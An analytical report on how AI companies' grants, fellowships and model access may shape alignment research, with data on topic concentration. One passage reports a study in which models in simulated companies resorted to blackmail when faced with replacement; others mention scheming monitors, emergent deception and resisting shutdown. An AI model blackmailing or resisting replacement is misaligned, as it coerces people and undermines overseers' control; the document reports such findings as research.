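*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. In a keyword search of titles and abstracts, about 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers mentioned a risk that arises once people are using a system.

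The overall gap is small, but it hides larger differences between topics. Strauss and colleagues' counts, converted here to rates, give the following picture:

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
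| Hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

Relative to their total output, company researchers wrote about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors twice as often as university researchers did. Both problems embarrass a company, but they also make its product less useful to paying customers. Misinformation mostly harms people other than those customers, and company researchers wrote about it a third as often as university researchers did. This pattern fits commercial incentives better than a general reluctance to study harm.

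The numbers behind the table are small, though. After Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for papers with authors at several institutions, the companies had the equivalent of only eight papers on misinformation and 24 on hallucinations and coding errors. Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words. Above all, the table compares company employees with academics, so it does not show what happens when a company funds a university.

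Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday harms on commercial incentives and on a concern with existential risk that companies and universities came to share. Much alignment research grew out of that concern. A company that funds work on powerful future systems rather than present harms might be protecting its business, or it might agree with many alignment researchers about what matters most.

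### Social media research as a warning

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half of the articles had an author who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, collaborated with their employees or received their money, but only a fifth revealed any connection to the industry.

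Articles on why people share misinformation had more company ties than expected by chance, while articles on how the platforms work had fewer. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring research on users' faults to research on faults in their own products. Other scientists cited the articles on platforms about twice as often, so they were more interested in the topic that companies favoured less.

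Support was also concentrated. The top 10 per cent of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with three or more articles in these journals were likely to have ties to companies. About a third of the academics who edited the articles also had ties. Companies may have made these people prominent, as the industrial-selection model would predict, or sought out people who were already prominent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell which. They also cannot tell whether the money changed scientists' priorities or went to scientists whose priorities already suited the companies.

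### The case for trusting companies' choices

Companies have good reasons to favour some topics when they fund research. An AI company sees how its models fail when millions of people use them, so it may know which problems are real and which arise only in artificial tests. Its engineers also know whether they could use a proposed fix. An academic funder without this knowledge might spend years supporting solutions to problems that do not occur in practice.

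Companies also control the systems that researchers need. An outside team that wants to study how a leading model behaves during training may have to work with the company that trains it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2025) treats this control as a danger because technology companies restrict the data that outsiders need and employ large research teams of their own. But because companies have this control, refusing their support could leave some important questions unstudied.

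Sponsored research is often good. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews of clinical trials which found that sponsored trials were more likely to favour the sponsor, although their methods were at least as sound as those of independent trials. In AI, companies do not seem to be avoiding safety as a subject. Strauss and colleagues found that 16 per cent of companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent of universities' papers.

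This case is strongest for problems in existing products, where companies can be excellent judges of which fixes will work. They have less of an advantage in predicting the failures of much more capable systems, since nobody has seen those systems in use. They also have a conflict of interest over research that might show they should delay a product or build a different kind of system. For both reasons, they can be poor judges of whether their whole approach is safe.

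### How to tell steering from good judgment

Changes in a field's topics are weak evidence that company money is steering research, because the technology changes at the same time. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), research on attacking models, training them to behave and building safeguards grew as companies deployed chat models. Independent researchers would probably have moved towards these topics anyway.

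Independent ratings of research topics could help in judging the companies' choices. *Expert Survey* (2025) reports specialists' average scores for the importance and tractability of many areas of AI safety and security, and multiplies the two to measure promise. For example, uncovering information that a model has learned but does not include in its output scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, while using one AI system's feedback to train another scored 3.1 and 2.8. If companies are using good judgment, topics rated more promising should mostly get more of their money. But if they are steering research away from findings that could hurt them, topics that might produce such findings should get less money than other topics with equal ratings.

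The existing ratings are too rough for this test, since some areas had only four raters. The raters would also need to be independent of the companies and say where extra money would help most. Experts might give a low score to a useful method because companies already spend plenty on it.

Winkle's cancelled contracts suggest a sharper test, which is whether companies keep funding grantees who report bad news. Outside judges could rate the quality of each project without knowing who paid for it, and separately record whether the findings were awkward for the sponsor. A company that simply wants good research should renew projects with awkward findings as often as other projects of the same quality. If it renews them less often, it is selecting for results it likes, even if it has never asked a researcher to change what they wrote.

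Such a test would need the companies' own records of applications, grants and renewals, because public sources are incomplete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that published acknowledgements and lists of awards had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. A public funder that wanted to disregard company-funded work, as Holman and Bruner recommend, would have trouble identifying that work unless it required applicants to declare all their company support.

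## Grants, fellowships and model access from AI companies

AI companies support outside alignment researchers with grants, fellowships, computing power and access to models. In most of these programmes, the company sets the topics, picks the recipients or supervises the work. A company can also give money to an independent body that awards it by its own rules, as OpenAI did with its gift to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

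The main programmes differ a good deal in how closely a company works with the researchers:

| | Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023–24 | Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 cohorts | OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | AI Safety Fund, 2024 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets topics | OpenAI, though applicants could propose others | Anthropic, whose mentors pitch projects | OpenAI | The fund's managers |
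| Who selects | OpenAI | Anthropic, with a partner that runs applications | OpenAI | The fund's managers |
| Who supervises | The grantee's own institution | Anthropic researchers | OpenAI researchers | The grantee's own institution |
| Money | $100,000 to $2 million | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend | Up to $500,000 or $600,000 |
| Help in kind | None stated | About $15,000 a month for computing, plus a workspace | Computing, model credits and a workspace | None stated |
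| Length | One year for students | Four months | Almost five months | Up to one year |
| Output due | None stated | A public result, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar | Openly available results, where safe |
| Jobs afterwards | No stated link | Over 40% of earlier fellows received offers | No stated link | No stated link |

### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. That December it opened *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for outsiders, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The programme offered grants to laboratories, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could also apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI particularly wanted people who had never worked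 on alignment, and promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

OpenAI listed "weak-to-strong generalization" as its first topic, followed by interpretability and scalable oversight, then a longer list that included honesty and evaluations. Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalization train a strong model with help from a weaker supervisor and check how well it learns, because people would be the weaker supervisors of a superhuman model.

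The first topic was the team's own new idea. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023) previewed the team's first paper on the idea that same month and mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, which OpenAI then moved into the grants. OpenAI also called alignment "a solvable machine learning problem" on its application page. A theorist, or someone who thinks safety requires a different kind of AI system, might have read that as a hint to apply elsewhere.

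Some of the money went to work that closely matched the list. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* announced $133,000 for the computer scientist Chien-Ju Ho to study when weak human supervision can improve strong models. The university did not name the grant programme, but the subject matches OpenAI's first topic. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* announced a Fast Grant for interpretability, centred on the research agenda of a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff. OpenAI therefore seems to have funded a plan Venhoff already had, so the grant is poor evidence that the call changed anyone's topic.

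Oxford put the acceptance rate for OpenAI's awards below 2 per cent. If OpenAI made 50 awards, for example, it had more than 2,500 applicants. If those it rejected moved towards its topics, as rejected applicants in Sweden did towards their funder's, OpenAI may have influenced many more people than it funded.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. The company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people according to Fortune (2024). Applications had closed in mid-February, so if OpenAI kept to its timetable, it had chosen the winners about two months earlier.

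At least some of the grants still went ahead. Oxford announced its award that November, six months after the team disbanded. But OpenAI does not seem to have held a second round, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists no named successor to the team. Grantees with good results had no obvious programme to apply to for renewal.

Some of the money for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants may have come from Eric Schmidt. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic organisations. This is thin evidence, but if the commenter is right, OpenAI decided how to spend at least $5 million of a philanthropist's money and put its own newest research direction at the top of the list.

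### Anthropic's fellows

Anthropic planned for only 10 to 15 people in its first fellowship cohort, which began in March 2025. The company explained in its announcement that working with outsiders had sped up progress on its own safety priorities, and that the field needed more researchers. Fellows had six months, and Anthropic wanted each to finish a paper as first or joint first author.

The programme has since grown to more than 200 fellows in total, and fellowships now usually last four months. Anthropic's advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 lists research areas including scalable oversight, robustness and control, interpretability, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. It also lists AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that people should respect. All the projects are empirical,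 and Anthropic expects them to fit its research priorities.

Two of the 15 potential mentors in the advertisement are Jan Leike and Collin Burns, whom OpenAI had credited as contributors to the Fast Grants announcement. Both companies' lists include scalable oversight and interpretability. Researchers who change employers can evidently take an agenda with them, so an approach may continue after the team that pursued it has ended.

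Over four months, each fellow receives about $67,000 in stipend and about $60,000 in computing. The total of $127,000 is roughly three times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. At that rate, 200 fellows would cost about $25 million, not counting the mentors' time. The true figure will differ because the terms have changed between cohorts.

Anthropic's figures for papers and jobs vary with the date and the cohorts they cover:

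| Published for | Fellows covered | Papers | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and July 2026 cohorts | "Previous cohorts" | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| January 2027 cohort | Past cohorts, with over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |

The fall from 80 to 65 per cent does not necessarily mean that later fellows did worse. The University of Chicago's more recent listing, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes the 80 per cent to a single early cohort, and some recent fellows may still be writing up their results. The job figures measure different things, since some people turn offers down.

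If nearly all of the 200 fellows have finished, Anthropic has hired about 70 of them to work on AI safety, based on its latest figure. The field had roughly 500 technical researchers in early 2024 and has grown since, but 70 is still a lot for one employer to recruit through one fellowship in under two years.

Not all future fellows will be alignment researchers. USC Viterbi (2026) lists five fellowship tracks for January 2027, including one on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired behavior) and one on the performance of machine-learning systems. Expertise in both areas is useful for safety research, but AI companies also need it to make their models more capable.

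### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship that will run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so it has no results yet. OpenAI's priorities for the fellowship are safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse.

These priorities differ from those of 2023. None of the top three topics on the Fast Grants list appears by name, although oversight of agents overlaps with scalable oversight. Most of the new priorities concern systems that people already use, whereas the earlier grants funded research on systems smarter than any human. OpenAI calls the list incomplete, and interpretability researchers may have won places. Still, a student who chose a topic to suit OpenAI in 2023 would have found that topic much less prominent when looking for the next award.

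The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after a New Yorker investigation into its treatment of safety. OpenAI had closed its team on readiness for very capable AI in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. OpenAI had probably been planning the fellowship for some time, so the timing, though it looks awkward, is weak evidence of why the company created it.

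The fellows cannot use OpenAI's internal systems, but the company chooses them and provides their mentors. The Next Web's description of them as working at arm's length from OpenAI therefore fits their access better than their research. Without internal access, outsiders also cannot do everything that a disbanded safety team could.

Both companies rely on Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, to host their fellows. Constellation also manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's programme. Fellows therefore meet people from outside the company sponsoring them, which probably exposes them to more approaches than their mentors offer.

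### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's size at more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund at first, which made it closer to arm's-length funding than the companies' own programmes. In its call for proposals on AI agents, AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), the fund promised that holding critical views of its funders would not disqualify applicants.

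That promise protects critics, but the fund's eligibility rules still exclude much research. From its first round, described in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund limited its grants to research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. In that round it approached researchers itself and asked for evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The 2024 calls on agents and on cybersecurity required projects to finish within a year. Either the deployed-model rule or the one-year limit would have excluded a team that wanted to build a new kind of AI system.

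In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 winning projects from more than 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, about seven concern biology or cybersecurity, such as an automated test for biological risks. The others are closer to alignment. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors meant to detect scheming without access to the model's internals, and a Toronto group is studying how sanctions affect groups of AI agents.

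The fund was also slow to announce its grants publicly. Applications for the call on agents closed in January 2025, and the announcement came more than ten months later, almost as long as the projects could last. Grantees may have heard privately much sooner.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own Forum took over the fund, removing the main separation between the fund and the companies. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on what the Forum considers urgent bottlenecks. The Forum might choose these projects well, but applicants who want to criticise its member companies now have to trust an organisation that depends on those companies.

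### Credits and access to models

Researchers without a grant or fellowship can ask for credits to use a company's models through its API, which lets a program send text to a model and receive its answers. Anthropic's usual award is $1,000, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. OpenAI's researcher programme offers up to $1,000. Both programmes cover only publicly available models. Anthropic gives credits for safety topics it considers high priority, while OpenAI lists areas of interest, from alignment to fairness, and accepts suggestions for others.

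An Anthropic fellow gets about 60 times as much for computing over four months. People close to the company can also get permissions that credits do not include. Ordinary credit holders must follow Anthropic's usage rules even when testing jailbreaks, and the company may act against their accounts if too many prompts break the rules. A researcher who works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption. Others can apply to the company's "bug bounty" programme, which rewards finding weaknesses in its safeguards.

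Anthropic has good reasons to be careful about granting access, since a criminal could also claim to be a safety researcher. But a young researcher abroad with no contacts at the company will find it much harder to test a good idea than a fellow in Berkeley would. Anthropic receives thousands of applications for credits each month and does not explain its rejections, so outsiders cannot tell which topics it turns down.

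Access to unreleased models is scarcer still. Anthropic reserves it for a very small number of testing partners. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to some forthcoming models. Under its *Early Access Terms* (2024), OpenAI could review researchers' prompts and withdraw access without notice, and researchers could not train another model on the outputs. That last rule protects OpenAI from competitors who want to copy its models, but it also rules out some safety experiments on them, such as the one in which Anthropic's fellows discovered "subliminal learning". They trained one model on numbers that another had generated, and the second model picked up the first one's preference for owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls.

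*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a standard way to describe outside testers' access, based on what they can do with a model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they have. Companies and testers now report this inconsistently, which makes it hard to see whether some research questions get deeper access than others. The paper argues that technical measures, along with safeguards that other industries already use, could deal with most of the risks of opening models further.

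### What researchers may publish

The public terms offer little evidence that companies suppress awkward papers. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its models' weaknesses and does not require approval before publication. It asks researchers to report security problems at once, and says it may take "appropriate actions" when a publication concerns security or misuse, which is vague enough to worry a cautious researcher.

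Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program Terms*, which cover a separate programme, applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals, and OpenAI can use grantees' names in its publicity. The terms describe the research as intended for public release. The AI Safety Fund favours open-source results but allows exceptions where openness could cause harm.

Fellowships are harder to judge because neither company's announcement explains who may delay or veto a paper. Both companies want fellows to produce something public, and regularly blocking papers would defeat that purpose. A mentor can more easily prevent an unwelcome result by never pitching the project, which no publication policy would reveal.

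### Where steering is documented and where it is inferred

The companies' documents describe what the companies offer and ask for, but not what researchers would otherwise have studied. Nobody has published a comparison of company fellows with similar applicants who just missed a place.

Companies have used topic lists to promote subjects they already work on. OpenAI did so with weak-to-strong generalisation. In June 2026 Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in a funding call worth up to $10 million on the safety of large groups of AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) presents the call as a continuation of the company's earlier papers. The call's four priorities are test environments, the science of agent networks, secure infrastructure, and oversight. Lower-tier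 grants go up to $300,000 and upper-tier grants up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

The claim that such lists change what applicants study is an inference from older sciences, and Myers's work on the NIH suggests that most applicants will already be working on something similar. A company's list can also widen the field. Google DeepMind and its partners are probably supporting a relatively neglected subject by funding work on groups of AI systems, since Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had no separate area for it.

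Mentors' influence on fellows' first projects is documented. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with them. MATS fellows also choose mostly from their mentors' ideas, so the practice is not unique to companies. But MATS draws its mentors from many organisations, while those who lead Anthropic's projects share an employer and its priorities. Any claim that fellows keep to a mentor's approach for years is an inference, mainly from the NIH's training of young doctors.

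The limits on tools are also public, and some restrict which methods researchers can use. OpenAI invites applicants for API credits to study how its models work "mechanistically", but an API does not let them examine the numbers inside a model. They can test its behaviour, or use another model whose inner workings are open. Thinking Machines Lab instead gives credits for its own training service, so many of its suggested topics involve further training, such as whether a model's safeguards survive retraining. The company had recently released two models that anyone can download and modify, so it has a direct interest in the answer.

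According to Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants*, projects last up to six months, with scheduled check-ins, and the company planned to review proposals within a week of the deadline. It judges proposals partly on how simple a method is and how easily others can reproduce it, which are sensible criteria for experiments. We can fairly safely infer that researchers with free credits for training models will design more projects that need them.

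The length of each programme is documented, but the claim that short deadlines push fellows towards experiments is less certain because it rests on Manso's reasoning about failure. Anthropic accepts only empirical projects, so making its fellowship longer would not by itself bring in theorists. OpenAI is especially interested in empirical work but does not require it.

Jobs may be the strongest incentive. Anthropic openly looks for fellows who would be interested in working there, and tells them that doing well may show they are a good fit. Over 40 per cent of earlier fellows received offers, so a new fellow has a reason to choose a project that a potential boss likes. Someone hoping for an offer might also avoid trying to show that the company's safety methods cannot work. There is no public evidence that fellows choose projects this way. They may have applied because they already agreed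 with Anthropic about what matters.

Hiring can change the research agenda even if no fellow tailors a project to suit the company. A newcomer who might have spent the next five years at a university, choosing topics with some freedom, instead works on an employer's priorities. That newcomer may later mentor others, and the approach could then spread much as in Holman and Bruner's industrial-selection model. The size of the effect depends on what the 70 or so people would have done otherwise, and some would probably have joined an AI company without the fellowship.

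### The companies' case for choosing the topics

Working with a company can get a solution into use quickly. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a few examples. The company says this became a key part of its safeguards for models that might help people cause serious harm. An academic with the same idea could have waited years for anyone to try it in a product.

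Fellows have also published results that embarrass their sponsor. In one project, they placed 16 leading models, including Anthropic's, in simulated companies where the models could read sensitive information and send emails. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, some models, from several developers, resorted to blackmail. Other fellows released tools that anyone can use to trace the internal steps of supported models.

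The blackmail study is good evidence that Anthropic does not simply suppress bad news. It is weaker evidence that the company would welcome all kinds of bad news, because its competitors' models behaved badly too, and the result supports Anthropic's argument that these risks deserve attention. A finding that only Anthropic's models failed, or that one of its main safety methods did not work, would be a harder test of its openness.

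Researchers' need for access to the most advanced models is a weaker reason for the fellowships than it may seem. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, which outsiders can also use if they have the money, and OpenAI's fellows have no access to internal systems. Fellows mostly gain advice, computing and contacts. These are valuable, but an independent body could provide at least the computing without choosing projects to suit a company.

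OpenAI already grants access partly without regard to topic in another programme, which offers academics a year of free use of its advanced models. The first wave drew more than 13,000 applications covering up to 65,000 people. University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* explains that OpenAI will fill the first 10,000 places by lottery among eligible applicants. The company still decides which scientific fields are eligible, but it does not rank applicants' ideas. It could award its $1,000 safety credits the same way after a basic check for misuse, at little extra cost, and researchers whose topics do not interest OpenAI would have the same chance as everyone else.

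## How concentrated alignment research is, and whether funding is the cause

If grants, fellowships and free credits steer alignment researchers, many researchers should be working on the topics that funders favour. But researchers may also cluster on a topic because its tools are cheap or its methods work, so measuring the clustering is only a first step towards explaining it.

### The effective number of approaches

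Simply counting approaches gives one with three researchers as much weight as one with 300. The effective number of approaches corrects for this:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σ (share of each approach)².

Suppose researchers divide their effort among six approaches, with shares of 50, 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. The squared shares add up to

0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.315,

and 1 ÷ 0.315 is about 3.2. The field is roughly as varied as one that splits its effort evenly among three approaches. With six equal shares, the effective number would be 6.

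The effective number of approaches depends mostly on the largest ones. In a field with shares of 50, 30, 18, 1 and 1 per cent, it is about 2.7. If the researchers in the two smallest approaches all moved to the third largest, it would fall only to 2.6, although the field would have lost two of its five approaches. Several approaches to alignment have only a handful of researchers, so any report of the effective number should also list the approaches that are close to disappearing.

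### Papers and posts

The widest recent count is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of Arb Research that Coefficient Giving paid for. It covers the year to the end of November 2025, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. The reviewers list papers and blog posts under 74 lines of work, which they sort into seven broad groups. Adding up the entries gives 772 in total:

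| Group | Share of entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour without looking inside the model | 29% | Training methods, AI control |
| Interpretability | 26% | Sparse autoencoders, lie detectors |
| Evaluations | 24% | Red-teaming, tests for deception |
| Theory | 8% | Mathematical models of agents |
| Many AI systems or many people | 8% | Conflicts between AI agents |
| Using AI to supervise AI | 3% | Debate between two models |
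| Safety by construction | 2% | Scientist AI |

The effective number for these seven groups is 4.5. It rises to about 42 for the same entries if each of the 74 lines of work counts as a separate approach. Both figures are valid because approaches overlap to different degrees. Two teams that train sparse autoencoders share most of their assumptions, but either one shares only some assumptions with a team that builds lie detectors.

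The choice of groups also affects how large an approach looks. Scalable oversight looks tiny in the table, but the reviewers put another 12 entries, on using AI to align AI, in the first group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the field differently, with one chapter on assessing risks and another on specifying, building and verifying systems. An interpretability paper could belong in either chapter, so a count based on those headings might show no interpretability cluster.

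The *Shallow review* has gaps. The reviewers spent about two hours on each line of work, used only public information and left out most research on misuse. They say they mostly captured work on problems that people can already write papers about, so the review probably understates how much slow theoretical work exists. It also lists some papers more than once.

The review cannot show whether the field is becoming more concentrated. It has about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but the reviewers searched harder in 2025 and changed their main categories. Someone would have to sort all three years' papers into the same categories to check for a trend.

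### People and money

Counting people gives a different ranking from counting papers. The *Shallow review* includes rough estimates of full-time staff for many lines of work:

| Line of work | Entries | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57 | Over 100 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 44 | 50–100 |
| AI control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Formal theories of how powerful AI would behave | 10 | 1–10 |
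| Filters and monitors for models in use | 6 | Over 100 |
| Scientist AI | 2 | 1–10 |

A count of papers exaggerates theory's share of the workforce and misses much of what companies do. The staff who build filters and monitors mostly work for AI companies, whose priority is a working filter rather than a publication. Theorists have at least one entry per person in the count, partly because a blog post counts as much as a year-long experiment.

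*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the staff of each organisation from its website, LinkedIn and publications. It finds about 600 full-time technical staff, up from about 300 in a 2022 estimate, and long-run growth of 21 per cent a year. Sorting the 604 people at active organisations into the analysis's 17 categories gives an effective number of 5.3 categories.

That figure depends heavily on a miscellaneous category, which holds 190 of the 604 people and includes organisations as different as Google DeepMind and LawZero. If each of those organisations had its own approach, the effective number would be 9.9. The analysis also assigns every organisation to a single category. It puts all 40 Anthropic staff under interpretability, although interpretability is only one of 13 Anthropic safety teams in the *Shallow review*. Moving 30 of them to other categories would cut interpretability's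 share of the field from 20 to 15 per cent.

The total is probably too low. A commenter on the analysis noticed that its estimates for past years rise with each revision, and calculated that the current estimate could be missing a third to a half of the field. The *Shallow review* estimates that over 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, adjusting models until their outputs look right. Most of them are on company teams that also make the products more useful, so whether they count as alignment researchers depends on the definition. Including them would make the field look far more concentrated.

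Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of alignment funding by approach. A single grant could greatly change such a breakdown. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution is roughly as much as all of Coefficient's technical safety grants in 2025, but hiring the people it pays for will take years.

### What the companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They chose the best category for each paper from its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39 per cent of the papers, interpretability for 24 per cent, robustness for 13 per cent and safety evaluations for 11 per cent. Safety by design had two papers, or 3 per cent.

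These shares give an effective number of 4.2. But the human feedback category includes both ordinary training on people's ratings and debate between models, which rest on quite different ideas. Splitting it into two equal categories would raise the effective number to 6.1.

Companies also publish some kinds of research more readily than others. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability results are fairly safe to release, while some research on attacks could help attackers. Interpretability may therefore make up a larger share of the papers companies publish than of the research they do.

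Delaney and colleagues also asked which topics companies had reason to study next, based on whether the work would improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation or make their products more useful. They expected three approaches to remain neglected: safety by design, the safety of groups of AI systems, and model organisms of misalignment. The last two forecasts now look doubtful, since Google DeepMind is helping to fund research on groups of AI agents and Anthropic's fellowship covers model organisms. Companies' interests can evidently change within two years, so a funder that wants to avoid duplicating their work needs a recent count of it.

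### The complaint about easy problems

Researchers could be spread evenly across topics and still all be avoiding the problems that matter. John Wentworth, the independent researcher whom the Long-Term Future Fund once supported, makes roughly this complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, though he lost them in the park.

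In Wentworth's main example, two newcomers get short grants. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its answers are misleading. After a few months she realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and keeps his funding. Funders can easily see that Bob has made progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it will help with much more capable systems.

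Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones. When their grants end, 10 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second have results, and funders renew only those people. Five researchers remain on hard problems and 30 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems falls from 50 to 14 per cent, even though no funder preferred easy problems and nobody changed topic. If funders also renewed half of the people without results, that share would be 41 per cent.

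Wentworth describes two other mechanisms. AI companies tend to adopt the safety theories most compatible with building AI quickly. Researchers also avoid a problem when they cannot see where to begin, then find reasons to work on an easier version. Wentworth blames this avoidance partly on recruitment through university clubs, and thinks the hard problems need people with about as much technical knowledge as a physics postdoc.

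Wentworth assumes in the post that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, and links to other essays for the argument. The post's selection model doesn't depend on that assumption. He concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

Critics replied that choosing tractable problems is often good judgement, because an experiment can show within weeks that an idea is wrong, while a theorist can spend years on mathematics without learning whether it applies to any real system. Others thought Wentworth had given up on Alice's problem too soon, since a method that fails in the worst case may still work in most cases. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, pointed out that most work in many fields is poor and that a few people make progress anyway. Wentworth answered that the poor work in alignment also attracts the most followers.

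Capable models have strengthened the case for experiments. The *Shallow review* describes emergent misalignment, a recent discovery that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. Researchers could hardly have found this in models too weak to hold a conversation. They also could not study whether a model's written reasoning reveals its plans until models reasoned in writing. These experiments bear on old theoretical worries about how goals generalise, although they can't show that a far more capable system would behave the same way.

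Some experts once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching, and many academics ignored GPT-2, an early ancestor of ChatGPT. One reply to Wentworth used this history to argue that critics are bad at predicting which modest results will lead somewhere. But the history also supports Wentworth's side, because it shows that researchers can overlook the most important work of their time, as he fears alignment researchers are doing.

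The two sides agree more than the post's tone suggests. In the discussion, Wentworth said that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. A large share for interpretability is therefore weak evidence of the failure he describes.

The *Shallow review* also indexes which lines of work could help with 13 problems that one school of thought considers central. It lists 29 lines of work for goals that fail to carry over to new situations, 26 for superintelligent systems that fool their supervisors, and only six for a system's incentive to resist correction or shutdown. It lists none for the problem that the necessary plans may be too complex for people to check, but this probably reflects how the reviewers assigned labels, because research on scalable oversight addresses that problem. The index suggests that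 researchers are aiming at several of the hard problems, but it is based on the reviewers' guesses about what each line of work would achieve if it succeeded.

### Why researchers converge

Grants don't explain well why iterative alignment is the largest cluster. AI companies pay most of the 500 or more people who work on it, and they would need such staff even if no foundation had funded alignment. Companies also pay for most of the work on filters, monitors and models' written reasoning. Newcomers who want a job have good reason to learn these methods, whatever foundations prefer.

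Cheap tools probably matter a great deal in universities. Delaney and colleagues note that academics can study interpretability without the largest models and can publish the results easily. Both advantages would attract researchers even if no funder preferred one approach to another.

Sparse autoencoders show how hard it is to separate these causes. The *Shallow review* says that roughly everyone funds them, and it lists 44 entries on them, more than on any other line of work except red-teaming. During the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on practical tasks and gave the method a lower priority. The many papers could mean that the method stayed fashionable after the evidence for it weakened, or that researchers were finishing projects they had already begun. If the number falls sharply in 2026, the second explanation will look more likely.

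Some evidence also suggests that popular methods work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which describes itself as an overview of intuitions, argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, for instance by following their developers' written specifications more closely. It adds that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Such results justify having many people work on current training methods, but they are less informative about theory, which mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet.

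An approach can also shrink for reasons unrelated to its funders. The *Field Growth Analysis* lists 18 people in "agent foundations", the mathematical study of goals and agency. Ten of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the subject but ended its technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy. One theorist it had supported thought the institute's pessimism had also persuaded others that the whole approach was hopeless.

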